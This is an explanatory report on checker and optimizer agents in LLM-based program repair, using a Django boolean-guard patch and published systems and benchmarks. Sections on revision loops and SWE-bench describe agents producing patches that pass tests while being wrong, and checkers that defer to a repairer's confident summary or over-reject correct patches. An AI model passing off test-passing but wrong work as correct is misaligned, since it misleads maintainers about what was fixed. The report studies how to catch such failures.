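# Checker and optimizer agents for reviewing and simplifying code patches

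## What the repairer, the checker and the optimizer each do

Automated program repair is the use of software to fix faults in other software. Current systems mostly rely on large language models: the model reads a description of the fault, searches the program for the cause and writes a change to the code. Some systems split this work among several agents. A *repairer* writes the change. A *checker* judges whether the change solves the problem and reports what is wrong with it, and an *optimizer* makes the change smaller or simpler without altering what the program does. (The name has nothing to do with making programs run faster, or with the optimizers that train models.)

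### Models, agents and patches

A *repository* holds a program's source files and the history of changes to them. Someone who finds a fault files an *issue report*, usually a few paragraphs of prose, perhaps with an error message. The repairer responds with a *patch*, a set of lines to delete from the source files and lines to add. Most repositories also contain a *test suite*, a collection of short programs that each run some part of the code on a chosen input and fail if the result differs from what the developers expect. To grade a repairer, researchers withhold some tests from the agents and run these *hidden tests* only at the end to decide whether the patch counts as correct.

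A language model by itself turns text into more text. A developer makes it an agent by adding instructions that describe its job, context such as the issue report and a few source files, and tools. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) studies five repair agents, whose tools let the model search a repository, edit files and run tests. An ordinary program runs each command the model outputs, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, until the model outputs no more commands.

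The three roles don't require three different models. One model can write a patch and then review it in a fresh conversation with different instructions, and the developer decides what to carry over from the first conversation. A developer could also tell a single agent to fix the fault, check its own patch and tidy up before finishing, so it is not obvious what separate roles add.

*SIADAFIX* (2025), a repair system with its own checker, gives one reason to separate the reviewer from the repairer. In experiments that preceded the system, an agent that continued another agent's work had to trust that work to some extent, and if the earlier work was wrong, everything after it was wasted. The checker is therefore meant to oppose the repairer and judge only the patch, ignoring how the repairer arrived at it. This is reasonable, but it is an argument from design experience, and it doesn't account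 for the model calls each extra agent uses, which the single agent could have used for a second attempt.

Systems name these roles differently, so it is safer to classify an agent by what it does to the patch than by its title. *SIADAFIX* has a "Bug Fix Agent", a "checker" and an "enhanced checker". In *MultiFixer* (2026), a "BugAnalyzer" locates the cause, and a "Coordinator" and a group of "Proposers" together do the repairer's work. A "patch refinement" phase follows, which could mean either correcting the patch or tidying it. Other systems use "critic", "validator" or "reviewer" for what this report calls a checker.

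### A patch that looks right

Django is a Python framework for building websites. Its users query their databases with Python expressions. For example, `Author.objects.filter(alias__isnull=True)` fetches the authors who have no alias, and changing `True` to `False` fetches those who have one. Django had always accepted values other than these two *booleans*, such as the number 1 or the string `'false'`, but it treated them inconsistently. A query with such a value could work while it was simple but silently go wrong once it had to join several tables. Discussion of the ticket *Prevent using __isnull lookup with non-boolean value* on Django's issue tracker led to the request that "we should raise an error for non-boolean values".

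*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses this task to illustrate how a coding agent's patch can fail. The agent added a guard in the right piece of code and a test for it. The first line below is the condition in the agent's guard, and the second is the condition that Mariusz Felisiak, a Django maintainer, had proposed in the ticket.

```python
if self.rhs not in (True, False):     # the agent's guard
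if not isinstance(self.rhs, bool):    # the maintainer's guard
```

Here `self.rhs` is the value that the user supplied. The agent's line reads as if it rejects everything except `True` and `False`, but it also accepts 1 and 0, because `in` tests for equality and in Python 1 equals `True` and 0 equals `False`. It does reject the string `'false'`, so a test that tried only strings would pass.

A patch is *plausible* if it passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that a correct program has to behave as intended across its whole operating domain, and a finite test suite samples only part of that domain. Correct patches can also differ from the developers' own. In a study Wu and colleagues cite, 45 of 177 correct patches differed in more than layout. A test written by the agent itself does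 little to establish correctness. Ceka and colleagues found that 17 to 26 percent of patches from SWE-agent, a widely used repair agent, passed the agent's own test for the fault but failed the real tests.

The defect in the Django guard is an *omission*, meaning that the patch leaves out behavior the task required. Omissions are hard to spot because nothing in the added lines looks wrong. They are also common. Guo and colleagues counted 76 omissions among 154 attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, along with 53 acceptable patches and 16 attempts that changed no code.

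The other nine were *regressions*, patches that break something that worked before. The ticket shows how easily one could arise. Felisiak could imagine "a lot of people" passing 1 and 0 instead of booleans, and an immediate error would have stopped their programs, so Django first issued a warning and introduced the error in version 4.0. The agent's flawed guard would not have raised an error for these people. A strict guard without the warning period might have been a regression, depending on whether undocumented, untested behavior counts as working. A checker cannot settle that from the issue report alone.

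A good checker might return something like this:

> I reject this patch because it still accepts 1 and 0, while the issue asks for an error on every non-boolean value. `1 in (True, False)` is true in Python, so `filter(alias__isnull=1)` still runs. Checking the type with `isinstance(self.rhs, bool)` would fix this. The maintainers should decide whether existing callers who pass 1 or 0 need a warning first.

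The most valuable part is the query with the 1 in it, since anyone who doubts the verdict can run it.

The optimizer has less to do in this case. Suppose the agent had also put its guard in a helper function that nothing else uses and had reformatted some neighboring lines. The optimizer could move the guard back inline and undo the reformatting, because neither change affects what the program does. (Ceka and colleagues found that agents' patches are typically wordier than developers' patches.) It could not delete the guard or replace the agent's condition with `isinstance`. The `isinstance` check is better, but it changes how the program handles 1 and 0, so making that replacement is the repairer's job. The greater risk is the opposite replacement. If an optimizer received the correct patch and rewrote its condition as the more readable `not in (True, False)`, it would bring back the omission,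 and a test suite that tried only strings would still pass.

### Scoring a checker

A checker can accept a patch, reject it, or decline to decide. Four rates describe how well it does, and Guo and colleagues report all of them:

- *Catch rate*: of the defective patches, the share that the checker rejects.
- *Over-rejection*: of the acceptable patches, the share that the checker rejects.
- *Coverage*: of all patches, the share on which the checker gives a verdict.
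- *Risk*: of those verdicts, the share that are wrong.

The table applies them to three imaginary checkers, using invented counts. Each checker reads the same 100 patches, of which 60 are defective and 40 acceptable.

| Checker | Defective: rejected / accepted / undecided | Acceptable: rejected / accepted / undecided | Catch rate | Over-rejection | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42 / 12 / 6 | 8 / 28 / 4 | 42/60 = 0.70 | 8/40 = 0.20 | 90/100 = 0.90 | 20/90 = 0.22 |
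| Rejects everything | 60 / 0 / 0 | 40 / 0 / 0 | 60/60 = 1.00 | 40/40 = 1.00 | 100/100 = 1.00 | 40/100 = 0.40 |
| Very cautious | 9 / 1 / 50 | 0 / 10 / 30 | 9/60 = 0.15 | 0/40 = 0.00 | 20/100 = 0.20 | 1/20 = 0.05 |

The checker that rejects everything has a perfect catch rate, because the catch rate is measured only on defective patches. It is still useless, because it rejects every good patch too, which its over-rejection reflects. The cautious checker is almost never wrong, but it leaves 80 of the 100 patches for somebody else to judge, and the 50 defective ones among them count against its catch rate.

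Risk also depends on how many of the patches were defective to begin with. If 90 of the 100 had been defective, rejecting everything would have carried a risk of only 0.10. In the GPT-5.4 set, 101 of 154 attempts were defective (counting those that changed nothing as defective), so a checker that rejected all 154 without reading them would have been wrong about a third of the time. A risk figure therefore means little without the share of defective patches, and a figure from a benchmark may not apply to a team whose repairer is better or worse.

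### SWE-bench Verified and the limits of its tests

Most studies of these roles use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real issues in open-source Python projects. OpenAI and a group of experienced engineers selected the tasks from a larger collection in 2024. The agent receives the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix. Its patch counts as correct if the hidden tests that failed without a fix now pass and those that already passed still pass.

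A patch that passes the benchmark's tests may still be wrong, partly because the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, took three repair tools' passing patches and ran all the test files in each repository, and 7.8 percent of the patches failed. They then had a model write tests that would pass with the tool's patch and fail with the developers', or the reverse, and it produced such tests for 29.6 percent of the patches. A patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix isn't necessarily wrong. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and found that 22 were certainly wrong and 4 were right, but they could not settle the other 51.

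In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for the same benchmark and ran them on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184, about one in five, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. One of their examples resembles the `isnull` guard. Django had to give a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can hold only a string. The original test tried only a string password, so 25 patches passed without converting the password to a string. The exact share of bad patches depends on the quality of the new tests. According to Wu and colleagues, the team found new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks that were too close to the developers' own solution, and had to revise or remove them.

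Project maintainers are stricter still. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) (a PR, or pull request, is a patch offered to a project), four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by AI models without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own strictness, because they accepted only 68 percent of the human patches that the projects had merged. Some of the rejected patches did not solve the issue and some broke other code, which roughly correspond to omissions and regressions. Others were just poorly written, and an optimizer might have helped with some of those. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and they had one attempt each with no feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, so the result is perhaps best read as a measure of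 how much work there is for a reviewer.

Hidden tests can also reject a patch that does what was requested. The test for the `isnull` task, which Debian keeps in its copy of Django 3.2, runs four queries with the number 1 and requires a deprecation warning with fixed wording. The request in the ticket was for an error, with no mention of a warning. A patch with the maintainer's `isinstance` guard that raised an error as requested would fail this test, just as the agent's patch did, and a checker's decision to accept it would be counted as a miss.

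Other tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks that one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4 percent. The most common flaw was a test that accepted only one particular implementation. These tasks were selected because the model struggled with them, so the rate for all 500 is presumably lower. OpenAI also found that leading models could recite some of the solutions from their training data, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

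## Connecting the roles: what each agent sees, returns and may change

An ordinary program connects the three agents. It decides which agent works next, what text that agent receives and when the work ends. A simple version looks like this:

```
 1  patch = none; objections = none
 2  repeat up to 3 times:
 3      patch = repairer(issue, repository, patch, objections)
 4      if the patched program does not build:
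 5          objections = the error message; start the next round
 6      verdict, objections = checker(issue, repository, patch)
 7      if verdict = accept: go to line 10
 8      if verdict = uncertain: stop; give a person the patch and the open question
 9  stop; return the last patch, marked "not accepted", with the objections
10  shorter = optimizer(issue, repository, patch)
11  verdict, objections = checker(issue, repository, patch, shorter)
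12  if verdict = accept: stop; return shorter
13  stop; return patch
```

On the Django task, the repairer's first patch might contain the guard `not in (True, False)`. The checker rejects it on line 6 and points to a query that passes `1`. The repairer switches to `isinstance`, and the checker accepts the new patch. On line 10, the optimizer moves the guard out of its unnecessary helper function. If the optimizer also changed the condition back to `not in (True, False)`, the check on line 11 should catch the change, and the program would return the longer patch the checker had already accepted.

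Nearly every line of this loop involves a design choice. Published systems differ in these choices, but papers rarely report tests of one option against another, so the case for an option often rests on argument rather than measurement.

### What the checker reads

A checker has to read the issue and the patch. It usually needs the rest of the repository too, since a changed function may have callers that the patch doesn't show. It is less clear whether the checker should read the repairer's working record, meaning the commands the repairer ran, their output and the model's commentary.

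*SIADAFIX* has two checkers. The basic checker reads the issue and the patch and decides whether the repairer must try again. The enhanced checker also reads the record of the repairer's work, mainly to give better advice for the next attempt. This split seems sensible because it keeps the repairer's reasoning from affecting the verdict, while the advice can still mention things the patch doesn't show, such as that the repairer never ran the tests for the module it changed. However, the description is not quite consistent, because the basic checker's prompt also tells it to review an "execution trace".

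The main argument against sharing the record, as discussed in the previous section, is that an agent that continues another's work inherits its assumptions. *SIADAFIX* offers this as experience from earlier experiments, but its published results have a single entry for "checker", so they can't show whether the record helps or hurts. There is also a real case for sharing part of the record, because if the repairer ran the test suite, a checker without the output has to run the suite again or guess the result. The output is evidence, while "all tests pass" in the repairer's summary is only a claim, so a program could pass on the commands and their output and leave out the commentary. None of the systems compared here does this, but it would be easy to try.

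The checker also needs the right statement of the task. *MAGIS* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) divides the work on an issue among several GPT-4 agents. A manager agent writes one task for each source file, a developer agent carries it out, and a quality-assurance agent checks the change against the manager's task, not the original issue. If the manager omits a requirement, the change can match its task fully and still lack that requirement.

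*SIADAFIX* has a related risk because its "optimizer" rewrites the issue before the repair begins, adding steps to reproduce the fault and criteria for success. (Despite its name, this component never handles the patch.) The rewriting seems to help the repairer, which solved 157 of 300 tasks with it and 142 without it. But a rewritten issue can contain a requirement that nobody asked for, and a checker given only the rewritten version would enforce it. It is safer to give the checker the original wording as well.

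Some checkers remember earlier rounds. *ACFIX* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) pairs a generator with a validator, both running on GPT-4, to repair smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The validator reads the source code, a description of the fault and the patch. From the second round on, its prompt contains only the updated patch, so it has to rely on the earlier conversation for the rest. A checker that remembers its objection can see whether the new patch deals with it. A checker that starts afresh each round is less likely to defend a mistaken objection for the sake of consistency, but it may raise a new one that contradicts an earlier one. A reasonable compromise is to use a fresh checker each round and give it a list of the earlier objections.

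A checker can also be given too much information. *SelfHeal* (Islam, Raza and Wardat, 2026) uses a fix agent and a critic to repair programs built on language models. The critic reads the test file, apparently the same one later used to judge whether the fix is correct. It doesn't run the file, but it checks that the new code has the functions the test needs, and it sends its reasons back to the fix agent. On SWE-bench Verified, these tests would be hidden. The critic might be less useful to a team that hasn't written its tests yet.

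### What the checker returns

If the checker returns only "reject", the repairer has no indication of what is wrong and may well change a part that was fine. The checkers in *SIADAFIX*, *SelfHeal*, *ACFIX* and *MAGIS* all return reasons with their verdicts. A useful reason includes an input, the result the issue requires and the result the patch would give, as in the Django review. A reason such as "error handling could be more robust" is too vague to act on or disprove.

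The order of the answer also matters, because a language model that writes its verdict first can't base it on reasons it hasn't written yet. The QA agent in *MAGIS* writes a comment, which a second call to the model turns into a yes or no. The checker in *SIADAFIX* writes its analysis before it fills in the `is_fixed` field.

That checker's prompt describes it as a "zero tolerance" reviewer and counts a partial fix as a failure. It must complete seven steps, which cover the cause of the fault and the behavior the fix should produce, but also performance, architecture, simplicity and whether the change would be easy to undo. Omissions are common, so it makes sense to be strict about missing behavior, but the long list is harder to defend because each item gives the checker another reason to reject a patch that solves the problem. A checker could list its remarks on matters such as performance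 and simplicity separately, and send the patch back only for a defect in behavior.

None of these four checkers can answer "uncertain". A forced choice keeps the loop simple, but it hides the difference between finding an error and being unable to tell whether there is one. Suppose the checker of the Django patch can't tell whether existing callers may still pass 1 and 0. Rejecting the patch would use up a round and give the repairer nothing to correct, while accepting it would hide the question from the maintainers. An "uncertain" answer helps only if the program handles it differently, such as by asking a person (line 8) or first running a test that could settle the question. The program should also count "uncertain" answers. The very cautious checker in the previous section's table was rarely wrong, but it left 80 of 100 patches for somebody else.

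### Who may write to the code

Under the simplest rule, only the repairer changes the patch until the checker accepts it. The critic in *SelfHeal* can compare two versions of the code, look up how a function works on the web and check the format, but it has no editing tool. It therefore has to explain any error it finds well enough for another agent to correct it.

*FixAgent* (Lee, Xia and colleagues, 2024), later renamed UniDebugger, gives the second agent more power, making it a checker, a second repairer and an optimizer. The first agent, Fixer, writes a patch, and the system runs the tests. If the patch fails, the second agent, FixerPro, analyzes the failure and writes a new patch. If the patch passes, FixerPro looks for performance problems and security holes and suggests ways to simplify it.

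This has some appeal because an agent that has just understood an error is well placed to correct it, and no detail is lost in explaining the error to another agent. A second repairer might also try a different approach when the first is stuck. But no other agent reviews the patch after FixerPro rewrites it. The tests still run, but a patch can pass them and be wrong. On Defects4J, a collection of faults from Java projects, *FixAgent* produced passing patches for 286 faults and correct patches for 197 of them. If a checker is allowed to edit patches, a separate reviewer should look at its changes.

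The checker can't edit the patch, but it may need to write a short script to test a suspicious input. The program can give the checker a throwaway copy of the repository, keep the script as evidence and discard the rest.

Another problem arises when several repairers write at once. In *MAGIS*, each developer agent changes one file and has its own QA agent. The program then merges the changes, but the published algorithm includes no review of the merged patch. One developer could add a parameter to a function while another leaves a call to that function unchanged, and each file might look fine to a reviewer that sees only that file. *Multi²Fixer* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026; called *MultiFixer* in the previous section) gives an example of this sort of fault in a Java project, where a change to a method's parameters requires matching changes wherever the program calls the method. The last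 check should therefore cover the whole patch, however many agents wrote it.

### When the optimizer runs

The checker runs before the optimizer so that the optimizer works only on patches that have passed the check and has a reliable version to compare its result with. If the optimizer ran first and deleted a condition that looked superfluous, and the checker then found an omission, the program couldn't easily tell whether the repairer or the optimizer had caused it. The repairer might then receive an objection to something it hadn't done. Running the optimizer first would save a step, however, since the checker would read a shorter patch and only once.

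Once a patch has been accepted, the optimizer has to preserve its behavior. If the optimizer fails, the program can return the accepted patch unchanged. *FixAgent* simplifies patches after they pass the tests, with no separate acceptance step. Some of the patches it simplifies are therefore probably wrong already, since 89 of its 286 passing patches were incorrect.

The checker's verdict applies only to the exact patch it read, so the simplified patch needs a second check. Even a small simplification can undo the fix, as the `isnull` condition shows, and the project's tests may still pass. The second check can be narrower than the first because it only has to establish that the accepted patch and the shorter one behave alike. The inputs from the checker's earlier objections are good candidates for this comparison. In the Django case, the program could run the query with the 1 again.

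If the second check fails, the pseudocode immediately returns the accepted patch. It could instead send the objection back to the optimizer for another attempt, but that hardly seems worth the risk for a patch that already works, unless the patch is so long that nobody would want to merge it.

The checker shouldn't do the optimizer's job. *SIADAFIX* prompts its checker to look for unnecessary changes and excessive complexity while deciding whether the fault is gone. If the checker rejects a correct but clumsy patch, the repairer starts changing code that works. It would be better for the checker to accept the patch and pass its comments on the code to the optimizer.

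### When the loop stops

A loop can stop because the checker accepts the code, because the tests pass or because it has reached a set limit. *SelfHeal* allows three versions of the code, *ACFIX* allows three more attempts after the first, and the limit in *MAGIS* is configurable. All three systems return the latest version if the checker never accepts one.

The checker hasn't had a chance to send back the latest version, which may be worse than an earlier one that passed more tests or drew a milder objection. The program can save every version and choose among them. On a benchmark, it makes sense to return something because a wrong patch scores no worse than none, but a team that has to read the patch may prefer a clear report of what went wrong. *FixAgent* does roughly this when no patch passes the tests. It displays FixerPro's analysis and starts another run, until it reaches a resource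 limit.

Three rounds seem to be enough for most tasks. The *ACFIX* loop ended after at most one further attempt in 109 of 118 cases, and *SelfHeal* with Gemini 3 Pro needed 1.32 attempts on average. A higher limit would rarely be needed, and when the extra rounds were used, they would also give the checker more chances to persuade the repairer to abandon a correct patch.

Starting a patch again is sometimes better than continuing to revise it. Hu and colleagues describe a fault in Mockito, a Java testing tool, for which GPT-3.5 failed to write a correct patch in five rounds of self-correction. When they showed it the failed patches together with the developers' patch, it picked out the right one. They think repeated self-correction tends to explore similar repairs. This is one example with an old model, but it supports starting again, which two other systems already do in some form. *SIADAFIX*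 makes several independent attempts at tasks it classifies as hard, resets the repository after each and uses a "selector" to choose among them. *MAGIS* goes back to the original file in every round and adds the reviewer's comment to the task.

Passing the tests is a convenient stopping rule, but revising patches until they pass can also let more wrong patches through. In *Multi²Fixer*, "refinement" means correcting the patch rather than simplifying it. A model revises the patch up to three times in response to compiler errors and then up to three times in response to failing tests. Hu and colleagues measured the effect on 372 faults that needed changes in more than one place. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passing patches rose from 77 to 162 and correct ones from 72 to 129, so the number that passed but were wrong rose from 5 to 33. With GPT-3.5, that number rose from 9 to 35. The loop still did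 more good than harm, but the more a system revises its patches to pass the tests, the weaker the evidence that a passing patch is correct. A checker that reads the patch after the tests would therefore have more errors to catch.

### How much the reviewing role added

Each system has an ablation, a comparison in which the researchers remove one component and run the rest. The table gives the number of tasks solved with and without the reviewing role. (The counts for *MAGIS* come from its percentages.)

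| System | Model | Tasks | Without the role | With the role | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SIADAFIX*, checker | Claude 4 Sonnet | 300 | 142 | 159 | 5.7 |
| Islam and colleagues, critic | Gemini 3 Pro | 37 | 19 | 22 | 8.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, validator | GPT-4 | 118 | 103 | 112 | 7.6 |
| Tao and colleagues, QA agent, with developers' comments | GPT-4 | 574 | 61 | 80 | 3.3 |
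| Tao and colleagues, QA agent, without those comments | GPT-4 | 574 | 50 | 59 | 1.6 |
| Lee and colleagues, FixerPro (passing patches, not necessarily correct) | GPT-4o | 806 | 140 | 192 | 6.5 |
| Hu and colleagues, compiler and test feedback | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 372 | 72 | 129 | 15.3 |

Every row shows a gain, but the rows measure different things. FixerPro writes its own patches, so its 52 additional passes reflect both review and a second attempt. It also raised the average cost of a run from about 5 to 12 cents. The other systems also cost more to run with a reviewer. What a single agent could do with the same budget is discussed in a later section.

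The largest gain, 57 additional correct fixes in *Multi²Fixer*, is probably the least relevant today. More than half of those fixes came from the stage that responds to compiler errors, such as a surplus brace, and no separate agent reviews the finished patch. A current repair agent normally compiles and tests its own work, so it would already get most of this benefit without a second agent. *SIADAFIX* is better evidence for reviewing itself, because its repairer runs tests and still solved 17 more tasks with a checker.

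The gain in *SelfHeal* comes from three faults where the critic detected a wrong fix and the fix agent then corrected it. The rows with and without the critic are otherwise identical, including the average number of attempts, which suggests that Islam and colleagues counted the first and last fixes from a single run. Another run might give one more correct fix, or five more, instead of three.

The two *MAGIS* rows differ in whether the agents saw the comments developers had written about a proposed change before the first code for it appeared. The QA agent added 19 solved tasks with the comments and 9 without them. Perhaps a reviewer is more useful when it knows more about what the project's developers want, but the numbers are small and the comments also helped the other agents.

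### Faults that come from the wiring

Some failures come from the connections between the agents and would remain even if each agent did its job reasonably well. The easiest to notice is a loop that never settles. In *Multi²Fixer*, a "Coordinator" agent decides which part of the code to repair next and may return to a part it has already repaired. Hu and colleagues looked at 16 faults that required changes in ten or more places, and in 11 of them the Coordinator could spend all 20 of its steps revising earlier repairs.

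The same can happen between a repairer and a checker if two objections conflict. The checker of the Django patch might demand an error for every non-boolean value and then, in the next round, object that this would break existing callers who pass 1. Each new patch would fix the latest problem and bring back the previous one. To detect this, the program can compare each patch with all the earlier ones and stop when one recurs. It should also give both agents the full list of objections, because the conflict is hard to see one objection at a time. Somebody has to decide what the software should do, because more rounds won't resolve the conflict.

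A wrong objection can also spoil a correct patch. *ACFIX* deals with contracts that let people call functions that should be off limits to them. In one real case, anyone could call a contract's deposit function, and an attacker used it to deposit fake tokens, causing a loss of two million dollars. The developers' fix allowed only the contract's "bank" to call the function. Allowing only the contract's owner to call it may look safer and would also have stopped the attacker, but it would have locked out the bank too. *ACFIX* reports three cases in which the generator wrote a correct patch, then switched to a more restrictive role like this after the validator objected.

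The validator's objections may have been wrong much more often than that. Without it, 103 of 118 patches were correct, so about 15 were wrong. With it, the generator had to try again in 77 cases. If the first patches were equally good in both runs, the loop sent back at least 62 of the 103 correct ones, which would be an over-rejection of 60 percent or more. Most of them evidently survived, since 112 were correct in the end. (The true rate may be lower. Token use rose by only a tenth, which is surprisingly little for so many second attempts.)

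To detect this fault, a team needs to keep every version of a patch and run the hidden tests on all of them afterwards, because some tasks will have a correct early version and a wrong final one. One remedy is to let the repairer contest an objection. If the checker thinks a certain input will fail, the repairer can run that input and return the output instead of a new patch. Agents can also debate using records of the running program.

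The opposite fault is a checker that defers to the repairer. The repairer ends with a confident summary, and the checker reads it along with the patch, then paraphrases it as a review. The logs would show such a checker accepting nearly every patch, regardless of quality.

In *SelfHeal*, the critic approved most of the wrong fixes, although the cause is unclear. With Claude Sonnet 4, the system fixed 21 of 37 faults and averaged 1.05 attempts per fault, or about 39 attempts in all, so only about two were repeats. A fault whose fix the critic rejected three times would have used both repeats, so the critic must have approved at least 15 of the 16 wrong fixes. The same calculation for Gemini 3 Pro gives at least 9 of 15. Raising the limit on rounds would not have helped with these faults, because the loop had already stopped when the critic approved the fix.

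The critic may have missed the errors because it ran no code. To test whether deference is the cause, a team can have the checker judge known defective patches twice, once without a summary and once with a summary claiming that the patch meets every requirement. If the checker catches fewer of them with the summary, the program should stop passing the summary on.

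## How a checker finds errors by reading a patch

The critic in *SelfHeal* judged fixes without running any code, and many other checkers do the same. One reason, according to *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), is that somebody may have to set up a separate environment for each task before a checker can run the patch. A checker that only reads code avoids this work but is less reliable than one that can also run tests. It can still find many errors.

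### From the issue to a list of requirements

Someone who opens the patch first tends to ask whether the code does what it appears to do. In the Django task, the guard `not in (True, False)` looks right, and a reader could easily move on. It is safer to start from the issue, write down what a correct fix has to do, and only then compare the patch with that list line by line. For the Django task, the result might look like this:

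| Value passed to `isnull` | What the ticket requires | What the patch does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| `True` or `False` | The query runs as before | The guard lets it through | Covered |
| `'false'` | An error | The guard raises an error | Covered |
| `1` or `0` | An error | The guard lets it through, because `1 == True` and `0 == False` | Missing |
| `1` or `0` in programs that already rely on it | Unclear | These programs keep working | Question for the maintainers |

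The third row exposes the omission. If the list had only repeated the ticket's sentence about non-boolean values, a checker might have tested a string, marked the requirement as met, and missed the omission. The list needs concrete inputs, especially ones that are easy to confuse with the permitted values.

The checker also has to look beyond the patch, which it can do without running the program. It can follow a changed value to wherever the program uses it. In the database password task from Yu and colleagues, this means checking what type the password can have and what type the environment variable accepts. The checker can also search the repository for every call to a changed function and check whether each caller still gets what it needs.

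### Google's two filters

In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2026) tested a review of this kind at Google. Their repairer, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed on most bugs, and developers had to read whatever it produced, so they added one filter before the repair and another after it.

The bug filter decides whether to attempt a repair. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads the bug's title and description, but none of the code, and answers "success" or "failure". The filter lets the repairer try only if the model gives "success" a probability of at least 0.5. The prompt includes five guidelines covering, for example, whether the report points to the exact code and whether a small fix is likely. Four of the researchers derived these guidelines from 50 other bugs.

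The patch filter first uses an ordinary program to discard patches that don't build or that fail tests closely connected to the changed files. Gemini 2.5 Pro then uses the bug report and the original contents of the files that the patch changes to write a "fix specification", a description of what a correct fix must do. It doesn't see the patch at this stage. In a separate call, the model receives the report, the patch, the specification and the results of any tests the repairer ran, and answers yes or no with an explanation. The filter also computes a confidence score. The score is zero for a no, and for a yes it is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its answer.

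The main experiment used 174 bugs that people had reported, each with a hidden test. The repairer made 20 attempts to fix each bug. The table shows how often a patch that got through the filters passed the hidden test, averaged over the bugs that still had a patch after filtering.

| Patches let through | Without the bug filter | With the bug filter |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11% | 21% (39 bugs left) |
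| Those with a yes | 16% | 29% (33 bugs left) |
| The top quarter by confidence | 21% | 35% (25 bugs left) |
| The top tenth by confidence | 29% | 53% (12 bugs left) |

Part of the gain in the left-hand column comes from building and testing the patches, which alone raised the rate from 11 to 14 percent. Adding a yes-or-no answer from the model raised it by only two more points. The confidence score was much more useful, but it requires a pool of patches to rank.

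These success rates cover only what a developer sees, and they rise partly because the filters discard many fixable bugs and correct patches. In 20 attempts, the repairer fixed 47 of the 174 bugs at least once. The published percentages imply that the bug filter kept only about 17 of those 47, along with about 21 bugs that the repairer never fixed. At the patch filter's top-tenth setting, a correct patch had on average a 16 percent chance of reaching a developer. Google's developers may well prefer 12 bugs with a one-in-two chance of success to 174 with a one-in-nine chance, but a team that wants as many fixes as possible would not. The 53 percent is also based on only 12 bugs, so one or two more failures would lower it noticeably.

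When giving a yes-or-no verdict on patches that had passed the build and the tests, the checker rejected 58 percent of the wrong patches and 24 percent of the correct ones. Only 19 percent of the patches were correct, so about seven in ten of those it accepted were wrong.

Cambronero and colleagues also tried a checker that had no specification and read the repairer's entire working record instead. It accepted almost everything, with a catch rate of 7 percent. This is consistent with the worry that a checker that reads the repairer's reasoning will adopt it, but the missing specification may explain the result instead. The difference was also smaller when the filter used the confidence score. The top tenth of patches then succeeded 22 percent of the time without a specification and 29 percent with one.

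### When the specification is wrong

One patch that the filter wrongly accepted was meant to fix a payment screen that showed whole amounts with an unnecessary ".00" after a customer applied reward points. The repairer changed a setting from `true` to `false` in the shared function that formats the amount, which removed the zeros everywhere the program used the function. The developers' fix made the setting an argument and changed only the calls that needed it.

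The specification named the right function, but it required the new format for every automatic update of the amount. The patch met that requirement, so the checker accepted it, even at the top-tenth setting. A search for callers would have shown that the change also affected screens the report didn't mention. The checker would still have had to infer that those screens should keep their zeros. Cambronero and colleagues think a human would probably have read the report that way.

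In another case, a page had to show a different link for results from a certain testing tool. The developers' fix recognized those results by a field called `ts_version`. The repairer guessed `archive_file`, and the specification contained the same wrong guess, so the patch matched the specification. A specification written without seeing the patch is only partly independent of it if the same model writes both from much the same files. The specification's author also reads only the files that the repairer chose to edit, so if the repairer edited the wrong file, the specification is likely to describe a fix in the wrong place.

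The method worked well on a bug that stopped a program with an error when it tried to fetch data for an empty list of tasks. Under the specification, the patch had to skip the fetch when the list was empty and keep the existing check that produced the error, which ruled out the easy but bad fix of removing the check. The patch met both conditions and passed the hidden test. The checker's confidence was 0.65, compared with 0.63 for the payment screen and 0.60 for the wrong field, so a team shouldn't rely much on a single patch's score.

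The patch filter also helped on bugs reported by software. For 198 crashes in which a Java program used an object that didn't exist, it raised the share of acceptable patches from 38 to 62 percent at the top-tenth setting. Another 50 bugs came from tools that watch a running program for faults such as memory errors, and each had a test that reproduced the fault. Among patches that passed this test, the filter raised the acceptable share from 50 to 62 percent, a smaller gain because the test had already removed the obvious failures. Even without the filter, a developer who looked at four patches that passed the test had a 74 percent chance of seeing an acceptable one.

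### Training a model to criticize code

Google's checker is a general-purpose model with a suitable prompt. Developers can also train a model for the job, usually called a *critic*. The main difficulty is finding out whether a criticism is right, because a person who rates it may not notice the error either.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. To keep the bugs from being too easy, the contractors were asked to check that an existing critic missed each one at least once in three tries. They then compared several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell whether a critique had found it.

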